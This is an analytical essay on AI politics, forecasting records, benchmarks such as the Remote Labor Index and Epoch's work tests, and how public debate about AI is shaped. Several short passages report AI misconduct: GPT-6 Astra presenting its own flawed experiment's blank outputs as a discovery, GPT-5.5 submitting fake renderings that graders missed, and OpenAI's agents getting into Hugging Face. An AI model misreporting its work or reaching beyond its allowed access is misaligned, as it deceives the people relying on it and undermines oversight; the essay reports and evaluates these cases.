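Democrats' gain of at least 262 state legislative seats is similarly hard to credit to opposing AI, because many of their candidates would have won without mentioning it. To isolate the effect of opposing AI, researchers would need to compare similar candidates, or similar towns, that differed mainly in their message. The ballot measures come closer to a fair test because voters answered a direct question about data centers, and several in Ohio passed with more than 70% of the vote. But the results don't show whether people voted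 yes because of noise, water, bills or AI itself.

Campaigns did treat the subject as important. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, just behind foreign policy, according to Hashim and colleagues. An issue that few voters rank first can still decide a close race, as gun control and abortion sometimes have.

### The view from Britain

Opposition may be less useful in a country that builds little of the world's most advanced AI. LabourList's 2026 opinion article *‘The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast’* argues that treating AI as a harm to resist "just doesn't work" for Britain. The British economy depends heavily on services and American technology investment. If Britain drove AI companies away, it would lose the economic gains and any influence over how people in San Francisco and Washington develop the technology. The article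 recommends using public pressure to redistribute the gains, protect workers and reduce AI's effect on the climate.

The argument is strongest against British attempts to stop or slow AI in general. It is much weaker against refusing a particular system, since a British hospital can reject bad software without affecting anyone's investment plans. In South Korea, which also wants to lead in AI, Hyundai's workers threatened to refuse robots and got a promise of talks. American opposition is valuable because it has leverage that Britain lacks. When voters in Ohio or Texas restrict data centers, they affect companies that have already planned to build there.

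### Waymo and the price of keeping a technology out

Opposition to AI could lead to more road injuries if it succeeds in blocking driverless cars. Waymo, the leading American operator, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). At that rate, a city that kept Waymo's cars off the road would have more than five times as many injury crashes on the trips those cars would have driven.

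Waymo produced this figure itself, and its accuracy depends on choosing the right human drivers for comparison. The distance Waymo studied is also too short to show reliably whether its cars are less deadly. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three deaths over that distance. A count of crashes also leaves out dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody.

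Mistakes of that kind led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to bar Waymo from freeways on November 11. The department said the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing there. It then paused freeway rides elsewhere too. Waymo had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), so most of the miles in its safety analysis were probably on ordinary streets. The 82% figure therefore can't show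 that the regulators were wrong about freeways.

The restriction also differs from most opposition to AI because a regulator imposed it over a specific fault and Waymo is working with the state to get it lifted. Waymo's cars can still use city streets, so the harm is limited to slower rides and any extra crashes that occur when passengers choose a human driver for freeway trips. A city that banned driverless cars outright would do far more harm if Waymo's figures are even roughly right. As with patients who die waiting for a drug, nobody could say afterwards which of the injured people the cars would have spared.

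## Which side has predicted AI better

Predicting AI correctly is different from winning votes over it, and harder to check. Most public predictions on both sides have no date, no way to tell whether they came true, and no stated level of confidence.

### How to score a forecast

People can score a forecast if it has a date, a result that outsiders can check, and a probability. "There is a 60% chance that an AI system will win gold at next year's International Mathematical Olympiad" has all three, unlike "AI will transform medicine."

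Forecasters often grade such claims with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81,

while someone who gave it 60% scores 0.6² = 0.36. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and a person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

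Exaggeration worsens a forecaster's Brier score on average, since lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, but one who says 100% to sound convincing can expect 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Campaigners face no such penalty, because audiences seldom go back and check. A single forecast is also weak evidence of skill, since events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten.

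Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known skeptic of language models, is one of the few people in this debate who have made a forecast that others can score. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do eight, Marcus pays $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage pays $20,000. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91%.

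AI already looks close to completing the proof task, though the Pulitzer task may take longer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says its new model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours.

People also tend to mix up two kinds of AI forecasts. Forecasts of capability are about what AI will be able to do, and forecasts of social effect are about what will then happen to jobs, prices or politics. The two sides have quite different records on these.

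### Predictions that progress would stall

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data. Marcus argued that making these networks bigger wouldn't be enough to make them reason reliably, and that researchers would have to combine them with older kinds of AI that follow explicit rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023.

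The essay's title was a poor forecast of progress. The essay itself is harder to score because it gave no deadline and named no result that would have shown there was no wall. Marcus was a little more definite by late 2024, when he wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that AGI would come, though not soon, and that he would bet a lot on language models giving diminishing returns "now or very soon".

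Some of his shorter-range forecasts were accurate. In March 2024 he correctly predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models about as capable as GPT-4, a price war, and no reliable fix for false output. His prediction that there would be no massive advance is more debatable, since OpenAI released its first model trained to reason step by step that September.

The literary magazine n+1 made a less careful prediction in fall 2025, writing that AI's rapid improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". As Transformer points out, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 within weeks. A year later there was still no sign of a stall. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of what models can do.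 The score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

n+1 also expected the AI bubble to burst, and it still might. That would be a financial event, though, and it wouldn't necessarily stop the technology. British investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, but the trains kept running.

Skeptics have been most wrong about mathematics. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Marcus can take some credit, because a language model working with a rule-following checker is roughly the hybrid he recommended in 2022. But his title would not have led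 readers to expect such a proof within five years.

### The panels were too cautious too

People who weren't campaigning for or against AI have also underestimated it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They expected the best model to get 12.7% right by June 2022, but it got 50.3%.

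The next year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel for the chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, said 2.3% on average, and the specialists said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 on that question and the specialists 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have earned a better score, 0.25.

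So critics of AI weren't the only ones to make these errors, and their dislike of the companies can't fully explain them. The errors also don't justify raising every forecast about AI. Both questions were about mathematics, where a computer can often mark answers automatically and developers can train a model by rewarding the right ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks like these and open-ended ones. They tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, and their expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

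### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete a whole freelance project. It uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers on the website Upwork had already done for clients. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

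An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The index leaves out physical work, projects that need conversation with the client, and a few other kinds that are hard to judge on a screen, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could do every freelance job.

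| When | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Washington Post (2026) wrote in January that the low scores cast doubt on predictions that AI would soon replace large parts of the workforce. This was a reasonable reading at the time, but ten months later the best score was more than 16 times the original one. The original paper contained some sign of this progress. Besides counting successes, Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare pairs of AI agents, and in these comparisons newer models came steadily closer to the human standard, even though almost all of them still failed.

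Better models account for only part of the mid-2026 jump. According to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *a significant increase in digital labor automation*, the new models also had stronger supporting software. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes a second agent that played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent bad work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models. American export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3%. Employers don't much care whether the improvement came from the model or from the software around it.

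AI had looked far better in another 2025 test, OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that the leading model did at least as well as the professionals in 47% of cases. Those tasks came with detailed instructions and needed little background knowledge, whereas freelance clients often leave a lot unsaid. That autumn, people could cite a credible result to argue either that AI was nearly ready or that it was nearly useless.

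A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that clients can save 41.3% of what they pay freelancers, because somebody has to check which projects the AI got right, and AI does this poorly. Xinzhiyuan reports that automated graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. It also reports that GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings in one 3D modeling job, which only someone who opened the 3D model could detect.

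Suppose that an AI attempt costs $50, checking it costs $40, and a client who rejects it pays a freelancer $200. The $50 and $40 are invented. At a success rate of 41.3%, the average cost of trying AI first is

90 + 0.587 × 200 ≈ $207,

which is slightly more than hiring the freelancer straight away. At a success rate of 80%, it falls to $130. AI can therefore improve enormously with little effect on the market, and then a further improvement of the same size can affect it a great deal. A critic who looks at employment and concludes that the technology has stalled could be making this mistake.

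### Optimists and their deadlines

Optimists have often been right about what machines would eventually do and wrong about when.

| Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | They couldn't in 1985 |
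| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No Tesla did |
| Musk, 2019 | Tesla will have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had none |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | True of many teams at Anthropic, but Google's share was about half |

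These predictions are famous because they failed, so they aren't a fair sample of what optimists have predicted. The same is true of "hitting a wall" as a sample of skeptics' predictions.

Simon and Newell, two of the founders of AI research, also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967. How late they were depends on what counts as important, which is why a forecast needs an agreed test as well as a date. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open for about 60 years. If that counts, they were 29 years late. If only something like the Riemann hypothesis counts, they were 59 years late.

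Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He went from predicting what AI could do to predicting its effect on society, with little reasoning to connect the two. In a 2025 article for Works in Progress, Deena Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

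Being ten years early should count against a forecaster, because people act on dates. A medical student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 gave up a well-paid career. It is also a mistake to treat a missed deadline as proof that something will never happen. Many people gave up on driverless cars around 2020, but Waymo now carries passengers in them.

Most recent claims about jobs are too vague to score. In May 2025, Amodei warned about entry-level white-collar jobs. Nothing on the scale he described has happened yet, but the five-year period he gave doesn't end until 2030, and he said only that it "could" happen. His warning would have been much more informative if he had given a probability for a particular year.

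### Testing AI on an office's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his work to find out how close it was to taking jobs at Epoch. The AI failed every task, but Ho predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

Epoch then built a larger test of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and gave it to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would expect a colleague to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

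The score was 65%, but Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as an important discovery about the models, which a reader who didn't know the subject might have believed.

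In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of capabilities. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would have.

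Skeptics can fairly cite this result against anyone who says AI can already replace a good researcher, but they should be careful about citing it as evidence that little is changing. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, AI will keep falling short on it for some time, even as the staff hand over more of their work.

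### Whether AI makes people more productive

Even people using AI have trouble judging how much it helps. In early 2025 the nonprofit METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when it was allowed. Economists and AI specialists had also predicted large gains.

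Critics still cite this trial, but the tools it tested are now very old. By early 2026, METR thought newer tools were probably speeding programmers up. It had trouble measuring by how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from inside an AI company. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new AI tools. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

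Anthropic's employees could not keep up with what their agents wrote, since reading all of it would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. Output per person therefore can't have risen anything like sixfold, and people's attention now limits how much the company gets from its agents. Junior technical positions have also made up a smaller share of its hiring, which fits Amodei's warning about entry-level work.

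These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is useless at work. An ordinary insurance office will probably see smaller gains than Anthropic for now, because Anthropic sells AI, knows how to use it and can rebuild its work around it. More code also isn't necessarily more value. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork, found a more complicated effect than either mass unemployment or no change: freelance clients are changing what they ask for, and projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours.

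Forecasts of social effects remain much less certain than forecasts of test scores, but a person can act sensibly on them without being sure. Marcus, for example, wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns would be enough reason to start preparing immediately, including by negotiating a global treaty. His bad forecasts therefore weaken his policy advice less than they would if he had told people to relax.

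### Form and meaning

One influential criticism of language models can survive any amount of progress. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller set it out in 2020 in a paper called "Climbing towards NLU", where NLU stands for natural language understanding. By *form* they mean the marks or sounds that make up language. By *meaning* they mean the relation between those forms and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument goes like this:

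1. Meaning links words to something that isn't words.
2. A model trained only on text sees the words and never the other end of the link.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from just one side of it.
4. So training on text alone can't teach a model meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller think it will have nothing useful to offer.

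Critics usually attack the third step. Text contains so much information about how things in the world relate to one another that a learner might reconstruct much of the world from it. For example, someone blind from birth can learn that scarlet is closer to orange than to blue. Bender and Koller could answer that this person already has a language grounded in other experiences. The second step is also dated, because developers now train models on images, on people's judgments of their answers, and on whether their code runs. Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to models that learn from form alone and accepted that richer training data might teach some meaning, so their conclusion may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

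Benchmarks can't settle Bender and Koller's claim that training on form "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". If a model passes a harder test, a defender of the argument can reply that it passed without meaning anything, just as the octopus in their thought experiment got through small talk. Transformer calls the claim philosophical for this reason, which seems right, but that isn't a fault in the argument.

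However, a claim that fits every test result can't predict any of them. A calculator can add up a bill without understanding what a dollar is. A computer has checked each step of the Riemann proof, so the proof is correct even if Claude meant nothing by "prime". Bender and Koller went beyond the principle when they tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced nonsense. Later models answer it sensibly, which counts against the octopus story as a guide to what language models can do, though not against the definition of meaning behind it. People who say "it only predicts the next word" and conclude that AI can't do a lawyer's research are basing a forecast on that definition, without any evidence for the forecast.

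Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They describe a language model as a system that stitches words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. The phrase became far more famous than the rest of the paper, which is mostly about harm from the energy used in training, prejudice in internet text, and datasets too large for anyone to examine properly.

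People can check those claims, which don't depend on what happens inside the octopus. The paper also warned that readers will find meaning in fluent text, whether or not any was intended, and will trust it too much. That danger was fairly small when the text was nonsense about bears, but it is greater with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can write up its own mistake as a finding.

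## How each stance affects public debate

Whether it wins or loses, a campaign can leave people arguing about AI with better information or with more confusion. A good debate meets at least four standards: people change their claims when the evidence changes, they describe their opponents accurately, the issues that attract the most attention don't crowd out important ones, and the people whom AI affects are heard. A debate can easily meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, two executives could debate automation fairly and accurately without hearing from any workers.

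### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Researchers who study present harms, such as biased software, have long complained that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from their work. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023). These researchers see the extinction-risk camp as better at recruiting students, placing allies in influential jobs and shaping how governments respond, and they feel it has been able to "hijack" the conversation. Some people in the extinction-risk camp deny having more resources.

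Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not tone.

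Participants then rated different outcomes. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI was capable of causing. They realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so they later asked about the two separately. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
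|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
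| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in Study 1, of causing present harms too. The only result that fits the distraction hypothesis came from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That difference just missed statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 didn't replicate it. Participants considered present harms much more likely than existential ones.

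Hoes and Gilardi say less about the group that read about AI's benefits. Their chart shows that this group, like the others, rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. But they don't separately estimate whether reading about benefits made people worry less about harm. The study is therefore some evidence that extinction warnings don't distract people from present harms, but it doesn't settle whether promises of abundance do.

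People reading headlines also don't have to choose between concerns, because they can worry about two things at once. Newspaper editors and foundations do have to choose, because front-page space and budgets are limited, and the experiments don't test how they do it.

A subject can get more coverage even as its share of the total falls. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026), a paper about company filings, calls this *dilution*, and calls it *displacement* when both coverage and share fall. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, eight of them about present harms. Fear of extinction then makes AI a bigger subject, and the paper runs 30 stories a month, 15 of them about present harms. The share about present harms drops from 80% to 50%, but readers get almost twice as many of those stories.

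Dilution seems closer to what has happened than displacement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds it largely unsupported, because attention to present harms hasn't fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. One of its examples is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks and signed others about current problems such as deepfakes. Displacement can still happen in particular places. If a foundation moves $1 million from research on bias to research on extinction, the bias researchers lose that money regardless of how much press coverage they get.

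People who campaign on present harms can misdirect attention too. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* cites a 2024 complaint by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, that progressive academics denounce the damage technology does and then study whatever new invention gets the most publicity. The complaint applies less to chatbots now that so many people use them.

### Casey Newton and the skeptics

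In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that outsiders mostly think AI "is fake and sucks", while people who work on it think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp. As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the industry's spending plans, and uses such as detecting bank scams and recreating the voice of a patient with ALS. He thought skeptics focused so much on silly mistakes, like miscounting the r's in "strawberry", that they overlooked what the same systems could do for a hacker.

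Newton presented Gary Marcus as the main source of the first camp's ideas, then conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Marcus replied that he uses speech recognition and satellite navigation almost every day, and that he had told Newton by email that AGI would come. Newton had said that Marcus's arguments were useful to people who do think AI is fake, and Marcus answered that some murderers probably like Taylor Swift's music. Marcus also called the choice between fake and dangerous a false one, because a program that gets facts wrong can still write propaganda or help aim a weapon.

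The most useful reply came from Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He argued that some technologies do damage because they work as intended on a huge scale, and others because institutions come to rely on them even though they don't work. His example of the second kind is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where a gun was fired. When The New York Times covered it in 2012, the main worry was privacy, on the assumption that the microphones worked. In 2024 the newspaper reported an audit that found the system wasted New York officers' time. Karpf admits that he has probably joked online that AI is fake and sucks, but he asks people to judge skeptics by their serious work.

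In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley, an education writer and self-described skeptic, sorted AI skeptics into nine groups, one of which is just Marcus. The others include cognitive scientists who doubt that more data and computing power will be enough for AGI, linguists who use language models in their research, teachers, artists, and Princeton computer scientists who like AI but think fears of doom are overdone. Riley asked whether each group believed that AI was fake or sucked. He answered "no" for seven groups and "kind of" for one, the neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only neo-Luddites.

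So Newton described a view that some people did hold, but he attributed it to far too many others. His critics were sometimes no more careful. Riley wrote that the neo-Luddites were "not the wing for nuance" and put Brian Merchant among them, though Merchant has since said there is little controversy over whether AI can write code. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* fairly objected that AI can be bad and dangerous at once. But it also called AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" of technology executives and engineers, though it acknowledged that Marcus expects superintelligence too.

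According to Karpf, Newton defended his labels in a follow-up on Platformer, *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. Newton's advice to prepare for much more capable AI looks good two years later. That doesn't make his account of the skeptics any more accurate, and Marcus had given the same advice.

### Whether the critics ignored the evidence

Transformer makes a more serious charge, that left-wing intellectuals settled on an opinion about AI and then stopped looking at the evidence. It quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which all say that chatbots merely predict or rearrange text. It compares this to the old conservative argument that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is right, but it doesn't measure how much heat the gas traps. Likewise, as the dispute over form and meaning showed, knowing that a model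 predicts the next word isn't enough to determine what it can do.

Critics also say the left is losing influence over the debate about AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future, and warned that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the rules for debating it. Transformer lists questions the left could work on, such as how governments could use AI to provide better services and how to design a basic income or a treaty to slow the race to superintelligence. It attributes the left's absence partly to changes at universities. Many researchers who expected fast progress left for companies, which had the computing power, so people who listen only to academics now hear mostly from researchers who doubted that progress would be fast.

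In the comments, one reader pointed out that the article quotes several sober left-wing criticisms of AI and then describes the left as refusing to listen. A historian wrote that humanities scholars care less about whether chatbots work than about how chatbots affect students, and compared the situation to giving students a calculator before they have learned to add. The historian also admitted that some colleagues insist ChatGPT gets everything wrong, and called this a way of coping.

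Merchant answered that the left was winning, and the midterms and the votes on data centers have since supported his claim. These results don't fully rebut Achiam, because a movement can block a data center without working out how a basic income would function. But the charge is much fairer against magazines than against politicians. Transformer itself makes exceptions for Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores. Bores said that his constituents came to him worried about what AI could do and didn't dismiss it.

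The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, draws on George Orwell's essay on Rudyard Kipling to suggest why critics' thinking might get worse over time. Orwell thought that a permanent opposition, unlike a ruling power, never has to ask what it would do in a given situation, so "the quality of its thought deteriorates". The newsletter says AI skeptics have been in opposition for the field's whole history except for two "AI winters", when enthusiasm and funding collapsed. It exempts three skeptics it considers responsible: Melanie Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and François Chollet, who has started a company to try a different approach to AI. In a comment, someone who appears to be one of the three politely declines the label of skeptic, saying that testing claims, including one's own, is a scientist's job.

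Orwell's argument about responsibility applies to anyone who never has to face the consequences of being wrong. Karpf points out that Sam Altman's promise that AI will "solve all of physics" helps to raise money, which Altman won't have to return if physics stays unsolved. Elon Musk told people not to invest in high-speed rail because his tunnels would make it obsolete. A forecast like that can stop a railway from being built even if nobody ever digs the tunnels. Karpf is therefore less forgiving of wrong predictions when the people making them have more power, which seems a sensible rule for both sides. Some opponents of AI now have power too. School officials in New York and Los Angeles have to decide what students may use instead, and the new governors who called for a pause on data centers will soon have to say what should happen when it ends.

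### Criticism that repeats the sales pitch

Critics can also spread the exaggerations they object to. Vinsel named this *criti-hype*, which *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) defines as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". Someone who warns that an app can control people's minds accepts the seller's claim that it works and disagrees only about whether that is good. A 2023 Vice podcast episode, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, applied the idea to warnings about extinction.

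Software marketed as able to detect emotions is the clearest case. Suppose lawmakers banned it at protests because they feared police would learn what the protesters were feeling. As *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains, such a law would leave employers free to use the software on job applicants. It would also support the manufacturers' claim that their product can read emotions, which would help them sell it elsewhere. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, but campaigners later got lawmakers to address the harm the software was already doing.

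The charge of criti-hype applies only when a warning overstates what AI can do. AI can find security flaws in software, so a critic who warns about that is making an accurate claim. Whether an extinction warning is criti-hype depends on how capable AI will become, which the two sides disagree about.

Hoes and Gilardi provide some evidence for the first half of Vinsel's theory, since their extinction headlines made AI seem more powerful, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It is much less clear that this helps AI companies. A person who comes to believe that AI could kill everyone might buy shares in those companies or demand a ban. After Jacob Coxon's warning, members of Congress called for new rules, which most advertisers would not want.

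Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, extend the criticism to street protest. They begin with graffiti in Montreal and placards showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water chatbots use, which have little in common except the label "AI". They argue that the label makes many unrelated programs sound like a single being with a will of its own, which flatters the companies and gives them something to blame. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Luccioni and LaCroix think that talk of "rogue" agents made a corporate security failure look like a quirk of the technology. They would like people to name the particular system they mean. For example, a small program and a giant language model can both look for breast cancer in a scan, but the language model uses far more energy.

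The advice is good, though Luccioni and LaCroix have no data on whether vague slogans help the industry, and they push the argument too far. They say that policies on "AI" must fail if the word doesn't refer to one class of technologies. Lawmakers often handle loose words by defining them for a particular purpose, such as "vehicle" in a parking rule. Vague protest can also lead to precise rules, such as the limits on data centers that voters approved in November 2026. Luccioni and LaCroix also repeat the claim that fear of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, without testing it. They say that the alarm comes mainly from people who run or invest in AI companies, which overlooks people like Coxon, who quit an AI company.

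### Vague language from AI's promoters

The people who sell AI are at least as vague as the protesters about what they mean by "AI". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel over the next few years, but that anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix object that climate research relies mostly on small, specialized programs, while large language models are behind the boom in data centers. Huang used "AI" to refer to both.

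Karasan measured something similar in S&P 500 companies' filings with US regulators. A language model sorted 26,279 passages about AI, and Karasan corrected its estimates using 1,000 passages that a person had checked. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, but the share that described AI the company was actually using fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. The number of passages per filing that described actual use therefore still rose about 3.3-fold.

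Reports of real use more than tripled, but they were diluted because most of the growth in AI mentions came from general or unclear statements, not concrete plans or trials. Such statements aren't necessarily hype, because a company may be warning investors about a real risk. But an investor who judged companies by how often they mentioned AI would greatly overestimate how much their use of it had grown.

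*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) considers researchers a key source of AI hype, which it defines as claims about a system made without support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. Taken literally, the definition also covers unsupported claims about what AI will never do.

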